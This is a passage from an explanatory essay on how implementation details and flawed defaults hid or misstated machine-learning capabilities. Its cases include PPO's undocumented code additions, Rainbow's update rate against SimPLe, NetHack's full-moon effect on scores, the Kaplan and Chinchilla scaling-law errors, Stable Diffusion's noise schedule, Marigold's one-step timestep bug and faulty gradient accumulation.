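PPO's own reputation rested partly on details that few people had examined. It came out in 2017 as a simpler successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization, or TRPO. Both methods adjust the probability of each action directly, and both try to stop the agent from changing its behaviour too much at once. TRPO does this with an explicit limit and some costly mathematics. PPO looks at the ratio

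ρ = new probability of an action / old probability

and clips it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising a good action's probability from 10% to more than 12% in one round. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers generally credited the clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned briefly or not at all. The TRPO programs used for comparison lacked them. One addition divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread. Others rescale the agent's inputs, choose the starting weights differently for each layer, or lower the learning rate during training.

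The researchers had enough compute to test every combination of four additions to PPO, 16 in all. For each combination, they trained PPO on two simulated robots with five random seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the best rate. Reward scaling, starting weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

They then tested PPO without the additions and TRPO with them, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. Including or removing the additions changed the scores much more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, in further tests, PPO did just as well without clipping, and TRPO with the additions matched PPO.

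The clipping also restrains the agent less than its description suggests. At the start of each round, the new and old probabilities are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not affect the first step. If that step overshoots the limit, the clipped term has a gradient of zero and does not pull the probability back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios during training consistently exceeded the limit.

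TRPO was therefore capable of higher scores than those published. It fell short because it lacked several useful techniques that the competing method happened to have. Its programmers had made no mistake, and changing a single line would not have closed the gap.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of test to more than 50 design choices, training over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They complained that papers seldom discuss such choices, which makes it hard to know what caused an advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

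### Rainbow against SimPLe

An old method can also look weak because nobody has tuned it for a new kind of test. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent designed to learn from only 100,000 interactions with a game, or about two hours of play. SimPLe learns to predict the next screen images, then practises in a simulation made from those predictions. It appeared to need far less real experience than Rainbow, a 2017 DeepMind agent that learns by replaying stored experience.

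The SimPLe paper did tune Rainbow, but only on Pong. It tested 12 combinations of three settings, with five agents for each, and trained them for up to one million interactions, ten times as many as the final comparison allowed. The best combination waited for 20,000 interactions before it began to learn, then updated the network once every four interactions, which allows about 20,000 updates in 100,000 interactions. Starting late and updating infrequently does little harm over a million interactions but wastes much of a run this short.

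van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. Suppose an agent has a perfect predictor and uses it only to imagine what follows from situations it has really met. If it also imagines only the actions it really took, it gets the same experience that replay would give it from storage. An imperfect predictor used in this way should not do better than replay. A predictor can help in other ways, for instance by letting the agent plan ahead from a situation it has never seen.

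Researchers let Rainbow update its network more often per interaction, to match SimPLe, and it beat SimPLe's scores with less experience and computation. According to the figures in *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022), its median human-normalized score was still only about 16%, so the retuned agent still played poorly.

*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compared SimPLe with an "over-trained" Rainbow, which was changed only to do many more updates, and found no clear winner. SimPLe did almost four times as many updates, even without counting the work of learning to predict the screen, and its full version took more than three weeks to train on 100,000 interactions from a single game.

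Rainbow's ability to learn quickly is a good example of a capability hidden by an inherited default setting. The infrequent updates suited the long training runs the agent was designed for. The comparison had made a learned predictor look necessary for learning from so little play, but much of the predictor's advantage came from extra updates.

### NetHack under a full moon

A sound agent can also score badly because its environment has changed. NetHack is an old dungeon game, drawn in text characters, with hundreds of kinds of objects and monsters. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the winning program had a median score of 5,300, only just above a beginner's. But one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters, scored over 30,000. *Katakomba* (2023) warns that simple averages are unreliable when scores vary this widely.

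The usual research software for NetHack makes the game harder than necessary. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many agents cannot see the menus they open, so they may press keys meant for the dungeon while a menu is open. Showing agents the menus and their possessions helped only modestly, so this flaw was hiding little ability in the agents tested. By September 2026, a much more capable system, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, had won the game through an ordinary text terminal. The model wrote its own interface and won on its third attempt, although Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, had expected a win to depend on a carefully handmade one.

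In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wolczyk, Cupiał and colleagues raised the best neural network score for the human monk in NetHack from 5,000 to over 10,000 by preventing the network from losing skills it had already learned. During this work, in 2024, a trained agent suddenly began to score about 40% lower, although its weights had not changed. The score dropped because NetHack changes some of its gameplay when the moon is full.

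NetHack uses the computer's clock to work out the phase of the moon. Set Side B's *The Worst Possible Day to Play Nethack* (2023) explains that a full moon raises the player's basic luck by one point, which mainly improves the chance of hitting monsters. The full moon also affects werewolves and similar creatures, and the taming of dogs. Better luck should help a player slightly, so the game is unlikely to have become 40% harder. The agent may have performed badly under conditions that were rare in its training, but the exact cause of the drop is uncertain.

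Repeating the test on the same evening would not have exposed the problem. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, the game checks the date whenever someone starts or restores a game, and each of its eight moon phases lasts three or four days. A thousand new games that evening would all have had a full moon, so their average score would have been precise but misleading. A few days later the score would have recovered by itself, and a programmer who had been changing the code could easily have credited the latest change. Setting the same date for every test would have removed the problem without changing the agent.

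## How flawed scaling experiments misdirected language model training, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2022, developers of large language models seem to have wasted much of their computing budgets because of flaws in other people's small experiments. Their training code worked, but they followed advice based on models at least a hundred times smaller and made their own models too big for the amount of text used to train them. In most of the reinforcement learning cases, by contrast, a flaw lowered the scores of the agent that contained it.

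### Choosing between a larger model and more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and computing the gradient takes about four more, so the total for training is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

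where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For a given C, doubling the size of the model halves the text it can read.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text for a given compute budget, C. They trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed simple power laws, now known as scaling laws. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5% when nothing else was limiting it. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, and the amount of text in proportion to C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

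In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that both exponents should be about 0.5. If a developer's computing budget grows a hundredfold, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times larger (100^0.73) trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 rule gives a model 10 times larger trained on 10 times as much text. If the budget grows ten-thousandfold, the 2020 rule gives a model 832 times larger and 12 times as much text, while the 2022 rule increases both a hundredfold.

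The large models of the time were trained on little text for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per weight. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion weights, was trained on about half a token per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight.

### A learning rate that fell too late

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study had gone wrong in its learning-rate schedule, the plan for changing the learning rate during a run. Language model training usually begins with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, because large early steps can throw the random starting weights off course. The rate then falls, often along a cosine curve:

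learning rate = peak × (1 + cos(π × t/T)) / 2

Here t is the time since the warmup and T is the planned length of the decay. Training progresses quickly at a high learning rate, but the weights keep jumping around good values. As the rate falls, the weights settle and the loss drops further.

Kaplan and colleagues planned nearly all their runs for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. This let them read off the loss at any earlier point instead of training a separate model for each length. But a tenth of the way through the learning rate decay, the rate is still at 98% of its peak. A run planned to end there would have gone through the full decay and reached a lower loss, so the loss read from the longer run makes short training look worse than it is.

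This could distort the scaling law as well as the individual losses. If short runs look bad, even a small computing budget seems to need a lot of text. Larger budgets then seem to need little more text, so most of the extra computation goes into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that an overlong schedule makes a run look worse. They tested schedules up to five times too long for the run, and the final loss was clearly worse once a schedule was more than 25% too long.

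Kaplan and colleagues had also tested many schedules on a model with 3 million weights and found the choice "mostly irrelevant", as long as the learning rate warmed up first and ended near zero. But those tests used complete runs, while their advice about computing budgets was based on incomplete runs, in which the rate never came near zero. As with the zero start state before R2D2, the original test was reasonable, but people relied on its result in conditions it had not covered.

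Their paper contained another warning sign. Their experiments with limited text showed that the amount of text should grow as N^0.74 to prevent overfitting. If a model reads each text only once, so that C = 6ND, this implies a model size proportional to C^(1/1.74), or C^0.57, which is much closer to the later answer than 0.73. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the 2020 paper's advice seems at first glance to contradict its own exponents, because adding data lowered the loss faster than adding weights.

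Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their trends for data and computation would eventually conflict, and wrote that their laws must break down by then. They conjectured that models might have extracted all the reliable information in text when this happened. They estimated that the conflict would occur at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described this as many orders of magnitude away. In 2021, DeepMind trained Gopher with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which was within that range.

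### Chinchilla and Gopher at equal computation

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and varying the model size within each gave 0.49, and fitting a formula to all the final losses gave 0.46.

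They first tested the result at 10^21 operations, where the 2020 rule gives a model of 4.68 billion weights and theirs gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Then they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Text read | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
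| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average score was above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, over a year later. It also took much less compute to run, because it had only a quarter as many weights.

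The comparison does not isolate model size perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues also replaced Adam with AdamW, the version with true weight decay, and slightly changed the mixture of texts and how they split them into tokens. They warned that over four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test material. They also had only one pair of runs at full scale.

Gopher was considerably smaller than the 2020 rule implied. The conversion that gives 4.68 billion weights at 10^21 operations gives about 485 billion for Gopher's budget. The smaller experiment is therefore the more direct test of the two rules, while Chinchilla's scores show how much the new rule improved on actual practice.

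### What had gone wrong in the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs, on models of 5 million to 901 million weights. They first imitated the 2020 method and then corrected it in stages:

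| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| 2020 method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

On a second text dataset, every figure was within 0.03 of these. The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 directly, then lowered it to 0.73 to account for small models having trained on batches that were too large. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they made a similar adjustment.

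The largest single correction was to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights and computation. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their count of weights because the trends looked cleaner without them. They also left out the computation in the last layer, which gives a probability to each of some 50,000 possible tokens, perhaps because that layer shared its weights with the embeddings. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the last layer takes a substantial amount. That layer accounts for about 94% of the weights used in computation in the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained, and 8% in the largest.

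This makes small models appear to need far less computation than they do. The largest of these models is 174 times the size of the smallest, but about 2,500 times by the 2020 count. If training text should grow by the same factor as the model, 174, then the model seems to grow 2,500-fold while computation grows 2,500 × 174-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This calculation doesn't include the further effect of the wrong computation figures on which model looks best for a given amount of computation.

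The learning-rate warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Under the later rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 5 million weights should train on only 100 million tokens, so its training would have ended with the learning rate at about 6% of its peak. Small models could do well only if they trained on enough text to get past the warmup, so the experiments overstated how much text was needed at small budgets. Porian and colleagues instead made the warmup last for as many tokens as the model had weights.

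The last correction was to the optimizer settings. The small models had been trained on batches of about half a million tokens, so they received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used smaller batches and retuned the learning rate. They also had to lengthen the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to set its step sizes, because gradients from small batches are noisier.

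Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right to suspect the schedule, but most of the error in the exponent came from the warmup at its start. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final version reached 0.50 with no decay. One likely reason is that the old schedule had deprived all the relevant runs of decay about equally, which raises every loss without necessarily changing which model size does best. At these budgets the best runs trained on at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Decay still lowered the loss substantially, including in the larger runs, so matching it to the run was good advice even though it did not explain the disagreement.

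Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, considered the counting error even more important. They simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, using the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. Leaving out the embeddings raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. With a tuned learning rate, changing the decay schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49.

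The two groups worked independently and agree that counting mattered a great deal and decay very little. They disagree about whether much else needs explaining. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the measured 0.88, which left a larger gap that warmup could help explain. Porian and colleagues also used about 1,000 times as much computation, so their experiments are the better guide to the original ones. They tuned their settings for models reading 20 tokens per weight, which could have biased their results towards that ratio, but their own analysis suggested the effect was small.

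The errors were hard to see in the curve of loss against computation. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the count made their computation look too low. Porian and colleagues found that these effects nearly cancelled, so the faulty and corrected set-ups gave almost the same curve.

### An error in the corrected result

The 2022 study had a flaw of its own, in the third of its three estimates. That method fitted the formula

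loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, the second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of reading too little text. The best model size is then proportional to C^(β/(α + β)).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues could not get the original data for their paper *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported fitted these points badly. At Chinchilla's scale it implied about 70 tokens per weight, while their other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they had used to train Chinchilla. They had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the original study probably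 had fewer than 500.

The original researchers confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging over 400 runs made every improvement in the fit look 400 times smaller, so the fitting program stopped early, when little improvement seemed to remain. The word2vec error also came from confusing a sum with an average. Rounding made the published formula less accurate, since shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

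Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.51 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, in agreement with the other two methods. The error had done little harm because Hoffmann and colleagues had not relied on a single method. But the corrected fit was much less certain. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, it was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

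Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same designs. The best ratio stayed at about 20 whichever sizes they used. They then deliberately altered the sizes. When they multiplied every size by the same number, the best ratio changed but stayed constant as budgets grew, whereas adding the same number of weights to every model made the ratio drift. This helps explain why the counting error in 2020 was so damaging, since it too affected small models much more, in proportion to their size, than large ones.

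*Skaling* (2026) reports that a new version of the formula generally predicts losses more accurately, including for models and datasets outside the range used to fit it.

### Hidden capability or mistaken conclusion

Developers in 2020 could have trained a model with Chinchilla's advantages over Gopher, using existing methods and the same amount of computation as Gopher. Gopher's weights did not contain the ability, so to get it, someone had to choose a smaller model, collect more than a trillion tokens of text and pay for another full training run.

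Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, at 2023 computing budgets, a developer who followed the 2020 rule would have needed about 3.7 times as much computation to match a model sized by the 2022 rule, and that this multiple grows with the budget. They assume that developers followed the 2020 rule until they switched to the 2022 one, but point out that for many models nobody knows whether this is true. Gopher's size suggests that some developers followed the 2020 rule only loosely.

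The case is therefore mainly a mistaken research conclusion, which then caused developers to miss a moderately large gain. The faults mostly distorted the small experiments, and the harm came from extrapolating those results to larger models. In a larger model, the last layer is a small part of the total and a warmup of 3,000 steps is a small part of the run, so the same choices would have done little direct harm to GPT-3 or Gopher. Porian and colleagues needed several corrections, not a one-line fix, to bring the scaling exponent from 0.84 to 0.50.

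The mistake lasted about two years, although correcting it did not require training a giant model. Porian and colleagues' final experiment, including the search for good settings, used about 1/1,600 of the computation used to train Gopher. It predicted a model size for Chinchilla's computing budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Nobody looked sooner, perhaps partly because larger models kept getting better, as the 2020 paper had predicted. Progress took more computation than necessary, but the mistake never caused an obvious failure.

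Later developers have often trained medium-sized models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which concerns only the lowest loss for a given training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by spending more to train a smaller model.

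## Image models given the wrong noise level, 2023 to 2024

The long warmup that distorted the small scaling experiments would have done little harm in a large training run. Similarly, a setting in image generators was almost harmless when the program worked in 50 steps but ruined its output when it worked in one. A related flaw in the training of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, kept it from making very dark or very bright pictures. In both image generator cases, the network received a different amount of noise than it had been trained to handle.

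### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the program takes a picture, chooses a time step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the picture with noise:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where b = √(1 − a²)

The noise is a fresh random number for every point of the picture, drawn with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fixed list called the noise schedule gives the value of a for each t. In Stable Diffusion, a is 0.9996 at step 1, about 0.53 halfway through and about 0.07 at step 1,000. The network has to estimate the noise from the noisy picture, its caption and t.

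The network needs the step number, t, because the right response to the same input can be opposite at different steps. At step 1 the input is almost entirely picture, so the network should leave nearly all of it alone, whereas at step 1,000 the input is almost entirely noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a high time step. It uses the network's estimate of the noise to calculate what the finished picture might look like, mixes that picture with the estimated noise in the proportions for a lower time step, and repeats. DDIM, a common procedure for this, often uses only 50 of the 1,000 time steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, typically a grid of 64 × 64 points with four numbers (channels) at each. A separate network then turns the result into pixels.

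### Training that never reached pure noise

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, pointed out that Stable Diffusion's training stopped short of pure noise. At the last time step, the network's input was

0.068265 × picture + 0.997667 × noise

Seven per cent of a picture is too little to reveal fine detail, but it can reveal overall brightness. The noise in each channel consists of 4,096 random numbers (64 × 64), and their average has a standard deviation of only 1/64, or 0.016. If a channel's average is one unit from the middle, the leftover picture shifts the input's average by 0.068, more than four times that standard deviation. The network could therefore detect the original's brightness even at the last step, and it learned to preserve that brightness.

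Image generation starts from noise with an average close to zero, which the network treats as a sign of medium brightness. Lin and colleagues found that every version of Stable Diffusion up to 2.1 produced medium-bright pictures, even for the prompt "Solid black background". Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, note that the model could not produce a black picture even after fine-tuning on a single solid black image. They explain that the pictures were otherwise so good because compressed pictures have much the same statistical spread as random noise, so the missing 7% makes little difference except to the broadest features, such as brightness and background colour.

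Nicholas Guttenberg proposed a one-line remedy in early 2023, known as offset noise. Weights & Biases' *Multi-Resolution Noise for Diffusion Model Training* gives the change, which in words is

new noise = old noise + 0.1 × one random number per channel

The extra number moves a whole channel up or down. Its typical size of 0.1 is larger than the 0.068 that the leftover picture contributes. The average of the input therefore no longer reliably indicates brightness, and the network learns to set the brightness itself. Guttenberg asked the developers of large models to include the line in their next big training run. The Weights & Biases article extended the idea to noise at many scales and reported that a few minutes of fine-tuning let Stable Diffusion make much darker and lighter pictures.

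Lin and colleagues objected that offset noise departs from the theory of diffusion and may make pictures too bright or too dark. Kutsuna (2024), in *Generalized Diffusion Model with Adjusted Offset Noise*, later proposed a model that gives this kind of extra noise a basis in probability theory.

Lin and colleagues' own correction has four parts. They first rescaled the noise schedule so that it ends at zero:

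new a(t) = (a(t) − a(1,000)) × a(1) / (a(1) − a(1,000))

This leaves a unchanged at step 1 and makes it 0 at step 1,000. The input at step 1,000 is then pure noise, so a network trained to estimate the noise only has to copy its input. They therefore trained the network to estimate a × noise − b × picture, which at the last step is the picture with its sign reversed. They also made generation start from step 1,000, which DDIM's official code did not do. They reduced the strength of "guidance", a technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt, because it overexposed pictures under the new schedule.

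They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with these changes for 50,000 updates of 2,048 pictures each. Because extra training might help by itself, they also trained an uncorrected copy on the same data. They generated pictures for 10,000 captions of ordinary photographs and calculated two standard scores. FID measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and the Inception Score is higher when the pictures are varied and easy to recognise.

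| Model | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Official Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 23.76 | 32.84 |
| Further training, no corrections | 22.96 | 34.11 |
| Further training, all four corrections | 21.66 | 36.16 |

The corrections account for 1.30 of the 2.10-point improvement in FID, and further training accounts for the rest. These gains are modest, probably because few captions of ordinary photographs describe a nearly black or white picture. In Lin and colleagues' published examples, only the corrected model produced the solid black background. They do not report separate scores for the four changes.

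The original schedule was an inherited default. Keeping a above 0 had a practical advantage, since some common formulas divide by a. Another popular schedule included a limit to prevent division by 0, although its leftover signal was only 0.00005. The default stayed in use after the correction appeared. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) found the flawed schedule in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face's *Control image brightness* presents the corrections as options that users can turn on.

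### Marigold and the missing first step

In *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), Ke, Obukhov and colleagues turned Stable Diffusion into Marigold, which estimates how far away each part of a photograph is. They fine-tuned it on 74,000 computer-generated images, which took about two and a half days on one consumer graphics card. Marigold's network receives a photograph and a noisy depth map, and removes the noise from the map. For their main results, they ran 50 denoising steps from each of ten random starts and combined the ten maps.

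They reported that accuracy improved with the number of steps, although most of the gain came within the first ten. This seemed natural, because image generators also do better with more steps. Other researchers came to regard diffusion models as accurate but slow depth estimators.

*Fine-Tuning Image-Conditional Diffusion Models is Easier than You Think* (Martin Garcia, Abou Zeid and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect better results from a single step. When a network is given pure noise, its best estimate is the average of all the pictures that fit its other input. For a text prompt such as "a dog", this is a blur of many different dogs. But a photograph usually fits only one depth map, up to some blurring, so the average should already be close to the right answer.

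In Marigold's 50-step runs, the estimated map hardly changed between the first step and the last. A single-step run should have produced a map much like the one from the first step of a longer run, but it returned noise.

The cause was the rule that selected the time steps. DDIM's usual code spaced them evenly upwards from 1, so a run of S steps began at time step 1,001 − 1,000/S instead of 1,000. The program supplied pure noise at the start in every case. The value of a shows how much picture the network had learned to expect at each starting point, calculated here from Stable Diffusion's schedule:

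| Steps in the run | First time step, old rule | Value of a there | First time step, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 981 | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 901 | 0.12 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 751 | 0.24 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 501 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9996 | 1,000 |

With 50 steps, the network started from almost the right time step, but with one step it received pure noise labelled as a nearly finished depth map. It returned the noise almost unchanged, as it had learned to do with nearly finished maps. Seven months before the Marigold paper came out, Lin and colleagues had described the problem and recommended the corrected rule, which counts down from 1,000.

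Martin Garcia and colleagues applied the rule to the original Marigold weights. They measured the average error as a percentage of the true distance, on photographs from five collections that Marigold had not trained on:

| Version | Time per picture | NYUv2 | KITTI | ETH3D | ScanNet | DIODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps, ten runs combined | 24 s | 5.5 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 30.8 |
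| Original, 50 steps, one run | 3.1 s | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 31.0 |
| Marigold distilled for speed, one step | 0.121 s | 6.5 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 31.5 |
| Corrected time step, one step | 0.121 s | 5.7 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 31.1 |

The corrected version's errors were slightly larger than those of the slowest and most accurate version on all five collections. The gap was widest on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Martin Garcia and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 200 times, and the rounded times in the table give 198.

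That figure compares the correction with the slowest way of running Marigold. Combining ten runs accounts for nearly a factor of eight, and the original paper had already reported that ten steps did about as well as 50. Judging by the times above, a single run of ten steps should take about 0.7 seconds. The correction would make that run between five and six times faster, which is still a large gain from changing one setting.

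Marigold's own developers confirmed the result in *Marigold* (Ke, Qu and colleagues, 2025). They reran the original weights with the corrected rule and got nearly the same one-step errors, including 5.7 on NYUv2 and 11.0 on KITTI. They found that one step was enough with the corrected rule, whereas the old rule needed at least four to ten steps, and they made the corrected rule their default.

The same setting had brought only slight gains in image generation, because people already used dozens of steps, and with that many the old rule started in nearly the right place. They used dozens because a single step, even with the right time step, gives a blurred average of many possible pictures. The mistake was serious only in very short runs, which few people had reason to try until they used diffusion models for tasks with one right answer.

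### Conclusions the correction overturned

Diffusion models can estimate depth quickly, contrary to earlier belief. The graph that showed accuracy rising with the number of steps had also been misread, because much of the rise came from the starting time step moving closer to 1,000, as in the table above. With the corrected rule, Martin Garcia and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added steps, though it stayed higher than under the old rule at every number of steps. They attribute the decline to errors that build up over the run, because the network trained on true depth maps with noise added but has to work from its own imperfect estimates.

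It is less certain that extra steps are harmful in general. When Ke and colleagues retrained Marigold in 2025 with the corrected rule and schedule, four steps did better than one on four of the five collections. Most of the differences were small, but on ScanNet the error fell from 6.6% to 6.0%.

Some of the work to speed up Marigold had been compensating for the flaw, much like the remedies for unstable BERT training. Its developers had trained the distilled version in the table to work in very few steps, but on four of the five collections it was less accurate in one step than the original weights with the right time step.

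GeoWizard, a related program that estimates both depth and the direction surfaces face, contained the same flaw. Correcting it cut the time per picture from 72 seconds to 0.254. On NYUv2, the average error in surface direction also fell, from 19.1 to 17.0 degrees. Martin Garcia and colleagues measured the 19.1 using the official code. They could not reproduce GeoWizard's published figure, which was already 17.0.

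They also questioned whether treating depth estimation as image generation was the key to Marigold's accuracy. Once a single step worked, they could train the network directly to reduce the error in its depth maps, without passing gradients through dozens of steps. This lowered the error on NYUv2 to 5.2%. The same training applied directly to Stable Diffusion gave 5.4%, so the intermediate stage of learning to denoise depth maps was largely unnecessary for accuracy. Correcting the time step alone would not have shown this, because the result required new training. Marigold's developers kept the generative approach, partly because it can return several plausible maps when a photograph is ambiguous.

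Single-step operation has since become a design goal. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) adapts a newer image-editing model to estimate depth in one pass, with the time step fixed throughout training and use. It reports errors 16 to 26% lower than the previous best on KITTI and ETH3D.

### Which abilities were already in the weights

Marigold's original weights already had the ability to work in one step. The comparison is unusually clean because the corrected and uncorrected versions used the same trained network. Anyone with a copy of the original model could have made the correction. Language models can also have mismatches between the code used to train them and the code used to run them.

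Stable Diffusion's missing range of brightness is harder to classify. Guttenberg changed the training, as did Lin and colleagues, which suggests the ability was latent in the method. Yet Everaert and colleagues got more varied brightness from the existing weights by changing only the starting noise. They added to it a faint random pattern with the broad brightness and colour statistics of 323 real pictures, at the strength the network was trained on. The resulting brightness was random and did not follow the prompt, although a user could also set the average colour by hand.

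The weights could therefore produce a dark picture from a slightly dark start. But the network had not learned to make pictures dark in response to a prompt, because its input during training had always revealed the brightness.

Two add-ons supply this missing choice without changing the original weights. *One More Step* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a module that corrects the start of the process. *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a separate network of 140 million weights that performs only the first step, from pure noise, before the existing model runs its usual 50. For the prompt "solid black background", this network lowered the average brightness of 100 pictures from 99.67 to 0.29. The original model still ran all the later steps, so most of the ability to make a black picture was already in its weights. But the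 add-on had to learn the first step, which it did from a collection of 2.3 billion captioned pictures.

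## Language models held back in training and in service, 2024 to 2026

Marigold failed when run in a single step because its developers had trained the network one way and their code ran it another way. Large language models have more places where such mismatches can occur, since companies usually train them with one program, run them with another and spread each calculation over many chips. Most of the flaws that programmers reported between 2024 and 2026 made training unstable or degraded a working service for a few weeks. The clearest case of a large hidden ability came from a badly matched prompt format, and correcting the format revealed the ability without any change to the model.

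### Averaging batches of unequal length

A large batch of training text may not fit in a graphics card's memory. Programmers avoid this problem with gradient accumulation, where the program processes several small batches and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. The result should match that of one large batch.

In most of the popular training programs it was not, because they averaged the losses of the small batches as if every batch contained the same number of tokens. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The correct mean is

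(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

but the faulty code computed

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Each token in the short batch had five times its correct weight, and each token in the long batch had a little over half its correct weight.

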